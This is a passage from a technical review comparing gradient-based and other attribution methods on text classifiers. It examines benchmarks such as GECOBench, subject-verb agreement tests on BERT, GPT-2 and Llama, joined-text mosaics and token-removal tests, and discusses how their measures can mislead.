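| BERT, new embeddings | Trained from scratch | Fixed | Trained | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT, tuned embeddings | Fine-tuned | Fixed | Trained | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT, tuned throughout | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Trained | 99.7% | 98.8% |
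| One-layer model | Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch | Trained | 99.5% | 85.1% |

The one-layer model's accuracy on the subject-only variant had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across five runs, so at least one run must have had low accuracy. The mask is a poor guide to what evidence an inaccurate model used.

The benchmark measures mass accuracy and compares each method with two baselines. One assigns random scores, and the other scores each word by the covariance between its weighted frequency in a sentence and the label. The covariance baseline does not use the model and gives a word the same score in every sentence. It sets a high standard for finding words associated with the label, but matching it is not evidence that a method is faithful to the model.

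Wilming and colleagues plot their results but give no values for Saliency or InputXGradient, so only the order of the leading methods and some rough levels are clear. On BERT, most methods stayed below .25 on the subject-only variant and often exceeded .25 on the all-words variant. Part of this difference comes from the size of the masks. The sentence about the aunt has eight tokens, including the full stop, so a heatmap that scored them all equally would have a mass accuracy of .25 with two masked words and .38 with three.

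Integrated Gradients did best on every version of BERT. LIME and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of baselines, also scored near the top. None of them reached the covariance baseline. On the one-layer model, nearly every method improved relative to random scores. InputXGradient did best there and came very close to the covariance baseline.

Wilming and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of pretraining, since a model trained only on balanced sentences has no earlier associations between gender and words like "kitchen". But the one-layer model also has far fewer nonlinear steps than BERT, which may also help because InputXGradient is exact for a linear model. LayerNorm may matter too. The paper lists an embedding layer, an attention layer and a classification layer, and does not mention LayerNorm. If the model has no LayerNorm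 at its input, its InputXGradient scores are not forced towards zero as they are in BERT. Training the small model with and without LayerNorm would separate the effect of LayerNorm from that of pretraining.

Wilming and colleagues also do not specify how they reduced the numbers for each embedding to one score. They used Captum's default settings, normalised the scores across each sentence and added up the scores of word pieces. With the defaults, adding up Saliency's output would give the L1 norm. InputXGradient's output is signed, but their version of mass accuracy requires scores between 0 and 1, and they do not explain how they handled the negative values. How they handled them could matter a lot on BERT, where the planted-token results suggest that the sign of an InputXGradient score is often wrong.

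Integrated Gradients had higher mass accuracy than InputXGradient. Captum's default baseline for Integrated Gradients is zero. If the calculation had used that baseline and BERT's whole input vector before LayerNorm, the two methods' scores would have been proportional and their mass accuracy equal. The calculation must therefore have differed in some way, for example by scaling only the word embeddings towards zero.

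Training the embeddings while keeping the attention layers fixed also improved mass accuracy. On the all-words variant, both versions of BERT trained this way scored higher than the version with only a trained classifier and the version tuned throughout. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's original embeddings contain gender bias, which reduces agreement with the mask. A simpler possible explanation is that when the attention layers are fixed, training can improve predictions mainly by changing the vectors of the gendered words, which makes those words stand out to the rest of the network. The heatmaps would then improve even if the original embeddings had no gender bias.

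In one example sentence with a female subject, InputXGradient gave a high score to "she" in the BERT model with new embeddings, but to "Bella" in the fully fine-tuned model. A pretrained model might well treat "Bella" as evidence of a female subject. Deleting the name and checking whether the logit changes would show whether the heatmap or the mask was wrong about this model.

### Subject-verb agreement

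For subject-verb agreement, the mask marks the verb's subject, such as "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are". Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used this mask on recurrent networks in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, before transformers became standard for text. They trained each network to predict whether the verb in a Wikipedia sentence was singular or plural from the words before it, then checked whether the word that each explanation method scored highest was the subject.

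The table covers correct predictions, with gradients taken of the logit. The quasi-recurrent networks, QGRU and QLSTM, replace part of the step-by-step processing with convolutions over several neighbouring words at once.

| Share of hits on the subject | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 | .48 | .23 | .63 | .19 |
| InputXGradient | .81 | .62 | .73 | .56 |
| Always the last word | .66 | .67 | .66 | .67 |
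| Random word | .27 | .27 | .27 | .27 |

InputXGradient did better than Saliency on all four networks. But a rule that always chose the last word before the verb beat Saliency on all four and InputXGradient on both quasi-recurrent networks, because the subject often comes right before the verb.

Poerner and colleagues also examined wrong predictions, which developers often want to understand. If a network wrongly predicts a singular verb, a singular noun elsewhere in the sentence may have caused the error. InputXGradient gave its highest score to a noun of the predicted number in 42% of the GRU's errors and 46% of the LSTM's, compared with 12% for random choice. Saliency did so in 9% of the GRU's errors and 19% of the LSTM's.

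Arras and colleagues removed the advantage of choosing the last word. In their 2025 benchmark of nearly 29,000 Wikipedia sentences, one to four nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and the verb, so a model can't get the verb's number right by copying the nearest noun's. They tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb hidden, while GPT-2 and Llama received only the words before the verb.

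These are language models choosing between two verb forms, without any fine-tuning for the task, so the results apply only indirectly to fine-tuned classifiers. The output to explain is the difference between two logits:

$$f = \text{logit}(\text{predicted form}) - \text{logit}(\text{other form})$$

For "The keys to the cabinet", the logit difference is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A word that raises both logits equally, for example by making any form of "be" more likely, does not change the difference, so the difference reflects only the evidence about grammatical number.

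The models chose the right form in 92% to 97% of the sentences, whereas always choosing the plural would have been right in only 67%, so they must have used evidence about number. That evidence need not all have come from the subject. In "These keys to the cabinet", "these" also indicates a plural, and BERT may also use clues after the verb, such as "their". Poerner and colleagues give the example of "few if any events in history are", where "few" is a reasonable clue but not the subject. Arras and colleagues scored only sentences that the model got right, which makes the mask more credible but does not rule out such clues.

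Mistakes in the mask can have a large effect on a method's score. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had used the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit, a method that splits a logit into contributions from a transformer's components, had a mean reciprocal rank of about .60 on the smaller GPT-2 in the earlier benchmark and .81 with the corrected data. This measure is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-scored masked token, averaged over all sentences, so a perfect method gets 1.

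### Results on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama

For Saliency, Arras and colleagues tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm, and reported whichever did better. Squaring does not change the ranking of tokens, but it gives the highest-scored tokens a larger share of the total. InputXGradient is the usual signed dot product. LRP and AttnLRP are the modified versions of InputXGradient described earlier.

The first table shows how often one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject. The random figures vary because BERT's inputs averaged 30 tokens, while the other models' inputs averaged 11. BERT's inputs were longer mainly because they included the words after the verb.

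| Subject in the top two | Saliency | InputXGradient | LRP | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | .775 | .292 | .688 | .775 | .080 |
| BERT large | .555 | .212 | .560 | .641 | .080 |
| GPT-2 small | .592 | .262 | .738 | .705 | .277 |
| GPT-2 XL | .579 | .321 | .823 | .779 | .277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | .283 | .365 | .690 | .884 | .241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .275 | .377 | .747 | .885 | .241 |

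The second table gives the share of the total positive score that fell on the subject.

| Mass accuracy | Saliency | InputXGradient | LRP | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | .245 | .095 | .208 | .260 | .040 |
| BERT large | .177 | .077 | .187 | .224 | .040 |
| GPT-2 small | .255 | .152 | .367 | .318 | .151 |
| GPT-2 XL | .265 | .198 | .407 | .351 | .151 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | .151 | .183 | .221 | .387 | .127 |
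| Llama 3.2 3B | .143 | .192 | .241 | .364 | .127 |

On BERT base, Saliency equalled AttnLRP in the first table and was close behind it in the second. Saliency also did well on planted tokens, but here the evidence consists of ordinary words with trained embeddings, so its advantage does not come only from adding unusual vectors to the vocabulary.

Saliency's success did not carry over to Llama. In the first table, Saliency closed 76% of the gap between random and perfect scores on BERT base, 44% on GPT-2 small and 6% on Llama 1B. On Llama 3B, its mean reciprocal rank was .311, slightly worse than the .326 of random scores. Testing Saliency only on BERT would not have revealed this. The evidence about number was present in Llama's gradients, because AttnLRP ranked the subject in the top two 88% of the time using a modified version of the same calculation.

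Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families. Input vector size may be one factor, because tokens with small vectors get larger gradients and could outrank the subject in Llama. Multiplying each gradient's length by the length of the token's vector would partly correct for this, but the benchmark did not include that variant.

On BERT, InputXGradient found the subject more often than random scores did, but less than half as often as Saliency. Rounding errors are unlikely to be the main reason. Arras and colleagues computed the BERT scores in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, so even the tiny part of the score that remains after LayerNorm would be well above the rounding error. They also report that changing the precision had almost no effect on their measures. The product may have used only the word vector, which would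 make its sign unreliable, or BERT's other nonlinear steps may have distorted the gradient too much.

LRP's changes to the gradient raised the share of hits from .292 to .688 on BERT base and from .262 to .738 on GPT-2 small. LayerNorm doesn't force GPT-2's InputXGradient scores to zero, so the gain on GPT-2 must come from correcting other problems. Those corrections may also explain some of the gain on BERT.

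LRP did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 and worse on BERT and Llama, so no single repair was best for all three families. ALTI-Logit found the subject most often on GPT-2, with .867 on the small model and .885 on the XL model.

A fourth measure in the benchmark is misleading. It counts a token as correct if its score is positive inside the mask or not positive outside it. InputXGradient did best, with values from .50 to .61, and Saliency did worst, with .04 on BERT. But Saliency's scores are always positive, so they count as correct on the subject and incorrect on every other token, whatever the model does. A useless method that gave every token a negative score would get about .96 on BERT. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure's assumption about signs is unsuitable.

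### Texts joined from different classes

For topic and sentiment classification, Poerner and colleagues shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each joined text. They counted a hit if the highest-scored word came from an original text whose label matched the prediction. One dataset contained newsgroup posts on 20 topics, and the other contained Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative.

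This mask includes evidence that a human annotator would miss. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network may well have learned to associate it with that topic. An annotator had not marked the name as relevant, but it counts as valid evidence when it appears in a hybrid document as part of the text from an electronics post.

The mask can also be wrong, because labels apply to whole texts, not individual sentences. A positive review may include "The service was slow", which a network would be right to treat as negative. If the network classified a hybrid document containing this sentence as negative, a heatmap that highlighted "slow" would still count as a miss. Poerner and colleagues accept that such cases make the absolute figures unreliable, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That seems reasonable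 when the errors affect all methods equally, but it is less clear that they do for methods that treat signs differently.

The table shows the share of hits with gradients of the logit. The CNN is a convolutional network.

| Share of hits | Yelp GRU | Yelp LSTM | Yelp CNN | Newsgroups GRU | Newsgroups LSTM | Newsgroups CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 | .61 | .67 | .68 | .45 | .25 | .79 |
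| InputXGradient | .88 | .81 | .86 | .79 | .59 | .89 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero | .84 | .85 | .87 | .81 | .60 | .89 |
| LRP | .92 | .91 | .86 | .82 | .79 | .89 |
| Random | .69 | .70 | .66 | .20 | .22 | .21 |

On Yelp, Saliency did little or no better than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues suggest this is because it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. With only two classes, "awful" affects the logit for "positive" as much as "excellent" does, so both words may have large gradients. When the network calls a mixed document positive, Saliency may rank "awful" first, which counts as a miss even though "awful" did affect the output. On the newsgroups, where a word typical of one topic may have little effect on the logit of another, Saliency did better than chance on every network.

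The CNN used ReLU units, which are linear when their input is positive. InputXGradient and LRP are nearly equivalent in such a network, and their figures in the table agree to two decimals. On the LSTM, whose gates multiply signals together, LRP was clearly better than InputXGradient.

On Yelp, using the gradient of the probability instead of the logit raised InputXGradient's share of hits on all five networks that Poerner and colleagues tested, by up to .09. A two-class network can represent evidence for "positive" by raising that class's logit or by lowering the other. A single logit reflects only one of these changes, while the probability reflects both because it depends on the difference between the logits. Using the difference itself, as Arras and colleagues did for verb forms, would also capture both changes and would avoid the tiny gradients that the probability produces for confident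 predictions.

### Mosaics and the sign of the score

*TextFocus* (2024) applies a similar design to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It calls each joined text a mosaic. Half of the texts in a mosaic come from a target class and the rest from other classes, with a separator token between them. Mosaics have four sentences for SST2 and Emotion (tweets labelled with one of six emotions) and two longer reviews for IMDB. They contain only texts that the model classifies correctly on their own.

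The measure uses every score in the mosaic, including negative ones. Sentences in the target class should have positive scores, and the other sentences should have negative scores. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of token $j$ in sentence $i$, $n_i$ for the number of tokens in that sentence and $C$ for the sentences of the target class. The intended measure is then

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j \max(0, s_{ij}) + \sum_{i \notin C} \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j \max(0, -s_{ij})}{\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j |s_{ij}|}$$

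This is the share of the total absolute score that has the correct sign, adjusted for sentence length. Random scores average about .5 on this measure.

| Average TextFocus | SST2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word token | .918 | .830 | .943 |
| LIME | .902 | .852 | .845 |
| Saliency, signed mean | About .5 | About .5 | About .5 |
| InputXGradient | About .5 | About .5 | About .5 |

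Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT also scored about .5. The paper concludes that these methods behave almost randomly, but for Saliency this conclusion applies only to the signed mean. DistilBERT, like BERT, applies LayerNorm to its input vectors, so a signed mean taken before LayerNorm is mathematically expected to score near .5. The result gives no information about the L1 or L2 norm.

The norms could not have done well on this measure either. Suppose a mosaic joins "a dull film" with "one great scene", and the target class is "negative". If "dull" scores .6, "great" scores −.6 and every other word scores 0, the mosaic gets a perfect 1. Saliency with a norm might give both words .6, since both affect the output. The mosaic would then get .5 because the score for "great" has the wrong sign, even though the scores pick out exactly the two words that matter.

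InputXGradient produces signed scores, so the measure is a fair test of it. Its result fits the planted-token tests on BERT, where the planted token often seemed to get a large score with the wrong sign. Integrated Gradients did well with all five special tokens that *TextFocus* tried as baselines. LayerNorm does not cancel the changes along a path from a nonzero baseline, so the signs of its scores can be useful.

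The mosaics have the same weakness as Poerner and colleagues' hybrid documents, because a favourable review may contain criticism. They also differ from the texts the model was trained on. *TextFocus* checks the effect of this with mosaics that repeat one SST2 sentence several times. Integrated Gradients ranked the tokens in each copy in nearly the same order, with an average similarity of about .9 where 1 means identical, so position in the mosaic made little difference, at least for that method. When the test used a DistilBERT with random weights, the average test score for Integrated Gradients on SST2 mosaics fell from .91 to .51, so its high scores depend on what the model learned.

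### Why the rankings differ

The agreement tests give the clearest comparison between networks because the task stays almost the same. InputXGradient beat Saliency on recurrent networks, Saliency beat InputXGradient on BERT and GPT-2, and both were close to chance on Llama. The measure can't explain this reversal, because every sentence in the transformer benchmark contains a noun of the wrong number. That should favour InputXGradient, which can give such a noun a negative score, yet Saliency still did better on BERT and GPT-2. The planted-token tests showed the same reversal between the LSTM and BERT.

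The tests on joined texts require the method to distinguish between classes, which is a second reason for the differences. Saliency's poor results on these tests are a fair criticism if a developer wants to know which words support a prediction. But finding every word that affects the prediction doesn't require distinguishing between classes, so joined texts with two classes underrate Saliency for that purpose.

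Integrated Gradients also gives mixed results. It led on BERT in GECOBench and on two of the three datasets in *TextFocus*, but with most baselines it did far worse than Saliency on planted tokens in BERT. Gradient SHAP was among the best methods in GECOBench and near chance in *TextFocus*. Both methods depend on a baseline, and Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their benchmark partly because users without a mask cannot tune such settings.

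There is little direct evidence on how Saliency and InputXGradient perform for fine-tuned BERT classifiers on natural sentences. GECOBench includes both methods but doesn't print their values or state how it reduces each token's vector to a single score, and *TextFocus* tests Saliency only with the signed mean. Running the L2 norm and both the signed and absolute versions of InputXGradient on GECOBench's sentences, and measuring precision@k, would provide much of the missing evidence.

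## Tests that remove or restore tokens

Most text datasets have no mask marking the known evidence, so the usual substitute is to remove or restore tokens in order of their scores and record how the classifier's output changes. If the scores are right, removing the highest-scored tokens should change the output a lot, and restoring them to an empty text should quickly recover the original prediction. These tests are meant to assess faithfulness rather than localisation, because they measure how the model responds.

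### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the activation curve

Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class and $T_k$ for the $k$ highest-scored tokens. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after removing those tokens, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T_k)$$

A good heatmap has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency value near zero. Both terms come from ERASER, a benchmark DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020.

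An activation curve, which doesn't require choosing $k$, plots the probability as tokens are restored to a text that starts with a placeholder in place of each one. The tokens return in order from the highest score to the lowest, and the probability is recorded after each step. The area under the curve is the average of these probabilities, so higher is better.

Suppose a classifier's input is "A dull lifeless film". The classifier gives "negative" a probability of .95 if the input contains both "dull" and "lifeless", .90 if it contains only one of them and .50 if it contains neither. The other two words have no effect, so the correct mask contains "dull" and "lifeless". The table uses $k = 2$.

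| Order of scores | Precision@2 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Activation area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, lifeless, film, a | 1 | .45 | .00 | .88 |
| dull, film, a, lifeless | .5 | .05 | .05 | .86 |
| film, a, dull, lifeless | 0 | .00 | .45 | .66 |
| Random, on average | .5 | .11 | .11 | .80 |

The second order puts "lifeless" last, and its precision is no better than chance. Its activation area is still close to the best possible because the classifier's confidence is already high once "dull" is restored. Similarly, its comprehensiveness is low because "lifeless" is enough to keep the prediction when "dull" is removed.

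All three measures track the probability of one class, which favours methods with signed scores. If a classifier calls "A dull film with one great scene" negative, restoring "great" early lowers the probability of "negative". The activation curve therefore penalises Saliency if it ranks "great" near the top. A pruning curve avoids this problem by removing tokens from the smallest absolute score to the largest and recording the squared change in the logits. A lower curve is better, and the sign of a score doesn't matter.

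### High activation scores, low precision

Ali and colleagues used both curves to compare InputXGradient with their repaired version, which holds attention weights and LayerNorm divisors constant. They replaced hidden tokens with the token for unknown words. The activation columns give the area under the curve of the correct class's probability.

| Dataset | Activation, random | Activation, InputXGradient | Activation, repaired | Pruning, random | Pruning, InputXGradient | Pruning, repaired |
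|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | .673 | .920 | .939 | 2.16 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SST-2 | .664 | .847 | .908 | 3.97 | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| Tweets, emotion | .516 | .652 | .750 | 4.25 | 2.09 | 1.47 |
| Tweets, hate | .640 | .772 | .838 | 9.12 | 6.69 | 4.88 |
| Tweets, sentiment | .484 | .651 | .713 | 2.87 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| Dialogue, sentiment | .460 | .591 | .635 | 2.54 | 1.57 | 1.48 |
| Dialogue, emotion | .432 | .529 | .606 | 1.92 | 1.43 | 1.08 |

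InputXGradient was far better than a random order on every dataset. On IMDB, it closed 93% of the gap between the random order and the repaired method. But in the planted-token tests on BERT, its precision was only .29 to .59. Several differences between the tests could explain the discrepancy.

The models differed. Ali and colleagues took the tokenizer and the embedding module from a fine-tuned BERT, which suggests that they trained the layers above from scratch. Their SST-2 model was 81.3% accurate, while an ordinary fine-tuned BERT reached 92.7% on the SST-2 development set in *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021). The input vectors may also have differed. If Ali and colleagues took gradients after the embedding LayerNorm, that LayerNorm could not have pushed the scores towards zero.

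The evidence was also spread over more words. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single word barely reduces a classifier's accuracy, so most texts must contain more than one useful word. Suppose a long review has ten words of praise and any three of them make the classifier confident. A method that ranks five of them first and five last has a precision@10 of .5, but its activation curve rises almost immediately. This would explain why InputXGradient came closest to the repaired method on IMDB, which has the longest texts. On the other six datasets, it closed only 56% to 75% of the gap.

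No other token in the text can substitute for a planted one. Suppose the probability of the planted class averages .5 until the token is restored and is 1 afterwards. A random order would have an average activation area of about .75. If InputXGradient ranks the token first in 29% of texts and last in the rest, as its results on SST2 suggest, its area would be about .65. InputXGradient could therefore do well on an activation test with ordinary reviews but worse than chance on one with planted tokens. The planted test is more relevant to a developer looking for a particular shortcut.

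Ali and colleagues did not include Saliency, so their results can't show which of the two methods is better.

Localisation and removal scores can rank the same methods differently, as a study of image classifiers shows. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 13 method variants on two networks and three datasets. InputXGradient came last on relevance rank accuracy, the pixel version of precision@k, with .601, but eighth on deletion, which rewards a quick fall in the predicted probability. The absolute gradient, which is Saliency for images, came fourth on relevance rank accuracy with .634 but last on deletion. It beat InputXGradient on insertion, the image version of the activation curve, by .346 to .293. The masks used to score relevance rank accuracy outlined the pictured object and may have left out background that the networks used, so neither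 ranking is clearly right.

### An early comparison of reductions

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues ran a removal test on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The models classified film reviews, tweets and sentence pairs from e-SNLI, where the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers masked the highest-scored 10% of the tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy. A smaller area is better, because masking the tokens the classifier relies on should lower F1 early. The figures are averages over five training runs.

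| | BERT e-SNLI | BERT reviews | BERT tweets | CNN e-SNLI | CNN reviews | CNN tweets | LSTM e-SNLI | LSTM reviews | LSTM tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, mean | 38.0 | 49.3 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 49.6 | 35.7 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Saliency, L2 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 | 34.2 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| InputXGradient, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 47.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 49.5 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
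| InputXGradient, L2 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 31.6 | 49.2 | 35.9 | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |

Random scores got 56.1 on e-SNLI, 49.3 on reviews and 56.5 on tweets. The mean version of InputXGradient ranks tokens exactly as the dot product does, and on BERT it was no better than random on e-SNLI and only one point better on tweets. The L2 version is a different method, which multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by its gradient and takes the length of the resulting vector, so positive and negative products can't cancel. In the invented example at the start, "film" has the products 0.8 and −0.8, so its dot product is 0 but its L2 score is 1.13.

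Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean did badly because averaging many values smooths out the differences between tokens. But averaging did not hurt Saliency, whose two rows are almost identical. Cancellation between positive and negative values explains both results if the Saliency scores were averages of absolute gradients, as they would be under Captum's default setting. A mean of the signed gradients would probably have done much worse on BERT.

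The paper concluded that gradient-based methods were the most faithful of those it tested. Its figures support this for the norms, but not for InputXGradient in its usual form. The evidence is also weak for reviews, where neither version of Saliency clearly beat random scores on BERT. There were only 199 test reviews, and results varied by about nine points between training runs. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, but BERT accepts at most 512.

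The dot product did worse than random on these reviews, but Ali and colleagues later found that it did far better than random on IMDB. Both datasets contain long film reviews, so the difference must come from the models, the vectors they used as input, or the design of the test.

### Decoder models in 2026

Decoder models such as Llama generate text one token at a time, and they can classify a review by generating the word "positive" or "negative". *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing token embeddings with zeros. The disruption score measures the probability of the correct next token as the highest-scored tokens are zeroed, and the recovery score measures it when only those tokens remain. The table gives recovery minus disruption, so higher is better.

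| | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| InputXGradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

In Known 1000 the model completes factual statements, and in SQuAD it answers questions about a passage. InputXGradient was near random on Known 1000 and IMDb but well above random on SQuAD. SQuAD is the closest of the three to a planted-token test, because Jantsch and colleagues kept only questions whose answer is one or two words in the passage. InputXGradient still did much worse on SQuAD than average attention weights. The plain gradient was near random on all three datasets, which is consistent with its poor results on Llama in the subject-verb agreement test.

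Layer-wise Target Propagation, the paper's own method, sends the direction of the correct answer back through the network and replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones. It handles the attention softmax the same way AttnLRP does. As in the agreement test, a modified backward pass found evidence in Llama that the ordinary gradient missed.

Jantsch and colleagues also measured how far the sum of the scores was from the logit. For InputXGradient on Known 1000, the average error relative to the logit was 1.01, about what it would be if the scores summed to zero. As described earlier, a residual stream like Llama's can make the scores small without forcing them to zero.

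Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a softer removal test that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. The test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score, otherwise sets it to zero, and measures how much the model's whole output distribution changes. It is seriously flawed because a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while Saliency kept 21 and InputXGradient 19. Random scores therefore got a better sufficiency result than either method, .132 against .087 and .086 (higher is better in this version).

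Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If two tokens have scores of .81 and .09, the expected share is .45. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the scores become .9 and .3, and the share rises to .6. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from .05 to .95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

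They applied the corrected test to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. The average scores for Saliency and InputXGradient never differed by more than .004. On sufficiency, both methods beat random scores by .07 to .10. On comprehensiveness, they were about .10 above random on one model and slightly below it on the other. More than half of the first model's advantage came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On SST2, removing the tokens with the highest gradient scores changed the output less than removing random ones in both models.

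The close match between the two methods is surprising, because InputXGradient usually gives quite different results from Saliency when it is computed as a dot product. The test requires scores between 0 and 1, so the InputXGradient scores may instead have been norms of the coordinate products, as in Atanasova and colleagues' L2 version.

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the three classification datasets, removing or restoring 5% of the tokens at a time. They recorded how often the predicted class differed from the original, so a higher rate is better for deletion and a lower rate for insertion.

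| | Llama, deletion | Llama, insertion | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | .246 | .152 | .259 | .140 |
| InputXGradient | .265 | .144 | .260 | .143 |
| Random | .231 | .213 | .238 | .224 |

Both methods were much better than random at insertion but only slightly better at deletion. Redundant evidence would produce this pattern, because a method would need to find only some of the useful tokens to restore a prediction but nearly all of them to destroy it.

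On IMDb with Llama, InputXGradient scored .129 on insertion, clearly better than the .172 for random scores. In Jantsch and colleagues' recovery test, on the same model and dataset, it did slightly worse than random. One test counted changes of class, the other tracked a probability, and the two used reviews of different lengths. A single score from such a test is therefore weak evidence about how a method performs on a given model.

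### Texts unlike the training data

A text with a third of its tokens missing is unlike anything in a classifier's usual training data, so the classifier's output may change because the text is unusual rather than because the missing tokens were evidence. Pham and colleagues trace this objection through several earlier papers, including a 2021 paper in which Hase and colleagues raised the concern that scores based on such texts don't match how people understand causes.

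Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of .90 for a text made up of only placeholders. For a negative review with an original probability of .95, keeping no tokens gives a sufficiency of .05, which looks excellent. For a positive review with the same confidence, keeping no tokens gives .85. These values reflect how the classifier treats placeholders and don't show which words it used.

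The way a test removes tokens can also determine which method scores better. Pham and colleagues compared leave-one-out and input marginalisation on BERT classifiers. Leave-one-out scores a token by how much the output changes when the token is deleted. Input marginalisation instead replaces the token with words that BERT suggests and averages the results. The table gives the area under the probability curve as the test removes up to 20% of the tokens, so lower is better.

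| | SST-2, tokens deleted | SST-2, tokens replaced by BERT | e-SNLI, tokens deleted | e-SNLI, tokens replaced by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | .424 | .507 | .251 | .333 |
| Input marginalisation | .473 | .492 | .391 | .282 |

Each method scored best when the test removed tokens the same way the method did. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and insertion have the same bias. This bias may also matter for gradient methods. Tests that replace tokens with zero vectors should favour InputXGradient over Saliency, because InputXGradient estimates the effect of that replacement. This makes InputXGradient's near-random results on two of Jantsch and colleagues' three datasets more discouraging.

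Replacing tokens with plausible words makes the altered texts more natural, but it may not remove the evidence. In "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of .98, so the most likely replacement is the original word. The test would then show almost no effect even if the classifier depended heavily on "stepping".

Another reply is to retrain the classifier after removal, a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the highest-scored tokens from every training and test text, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures its accuracy. Texts with missing tokens are then normal for the new classifier, and a larger loss of accuracy suggests that the deleted tokens held more of the evidence. Pham and colleagues trained five models for each setting on SST-2. With 10% of the tokens removed, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 74.6% for leave-one-out and 76.2%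 for input marginalisation. With larger shares removed, they found no significant difference between the two methods, so leave-one-out largely lost the clear advantage it had in the deletion test.

However, a retrained classifier can learn to use other evidence. Suppose the original classifier relies only on "zq", although words like "dull" also predict the label. A correct heatmap highlights "zq", but a classifier retrained without "zq" can learn from "dull" and stay accurate, so the correct heatmap would get a poor score. ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed tokens carried, which is closer to an association mask than to a mask based on the model.

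Zhao and Shan also responded with soft removal, which uses the whole range of scores instead of cutting the text at a fixed rank. But each sampled text still contains zero vectors in place of some tokens. Huang and Chan accept that these inputs may differ from natural text even after their correction. Removing a token also changes the attention weights, so they ran a version that reuses the weights from the original text. Saliency and InputXGradient were among the better methods on sufficiency in that version, but it measures only what the tokens contribute as content and leaves out any influence on attention.

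A developer can also hide random tokens during training so that the classifier learns to handle incomplete texts. BERT's pretraining already does this with the mask token, but ordinary fine-tuning for classification doesn't. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same classifier that the heatmaps explain. However, random masking rarely hides all the strongest evidence at once, so a text without its highest-scored tokens may still be unusual. Applying this approach to a classifier already in use would also mean training a replacement, which might rely on different words.

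## Tests with nothing to find, and models with misleading gradients

Every test so far used texts that contain evidence for a label, so these tests can't show what a method highlights when there is no evidence. For example, a method that tends to favour the first word would do well on texts with early evidence but highlight an irrelevant word in others. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for such tendencies by training classifiers on random labels.

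### Classifiers trained on noise

Kamp and colleagues made three artificial datasets of 10,000 texts, with 20 tokens in each text. In the first, every token is "table", "the" or a full stop, chosen at random. The second uses only full stops and commas. In the third, each text is a set of punctuation marks in random order, with no mark repeated. They gave each text one of two labels at random, so neither the position nor the type of a token predicts the label. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on each dataset with ten random seeds, and the models did no better than chance on new texts.

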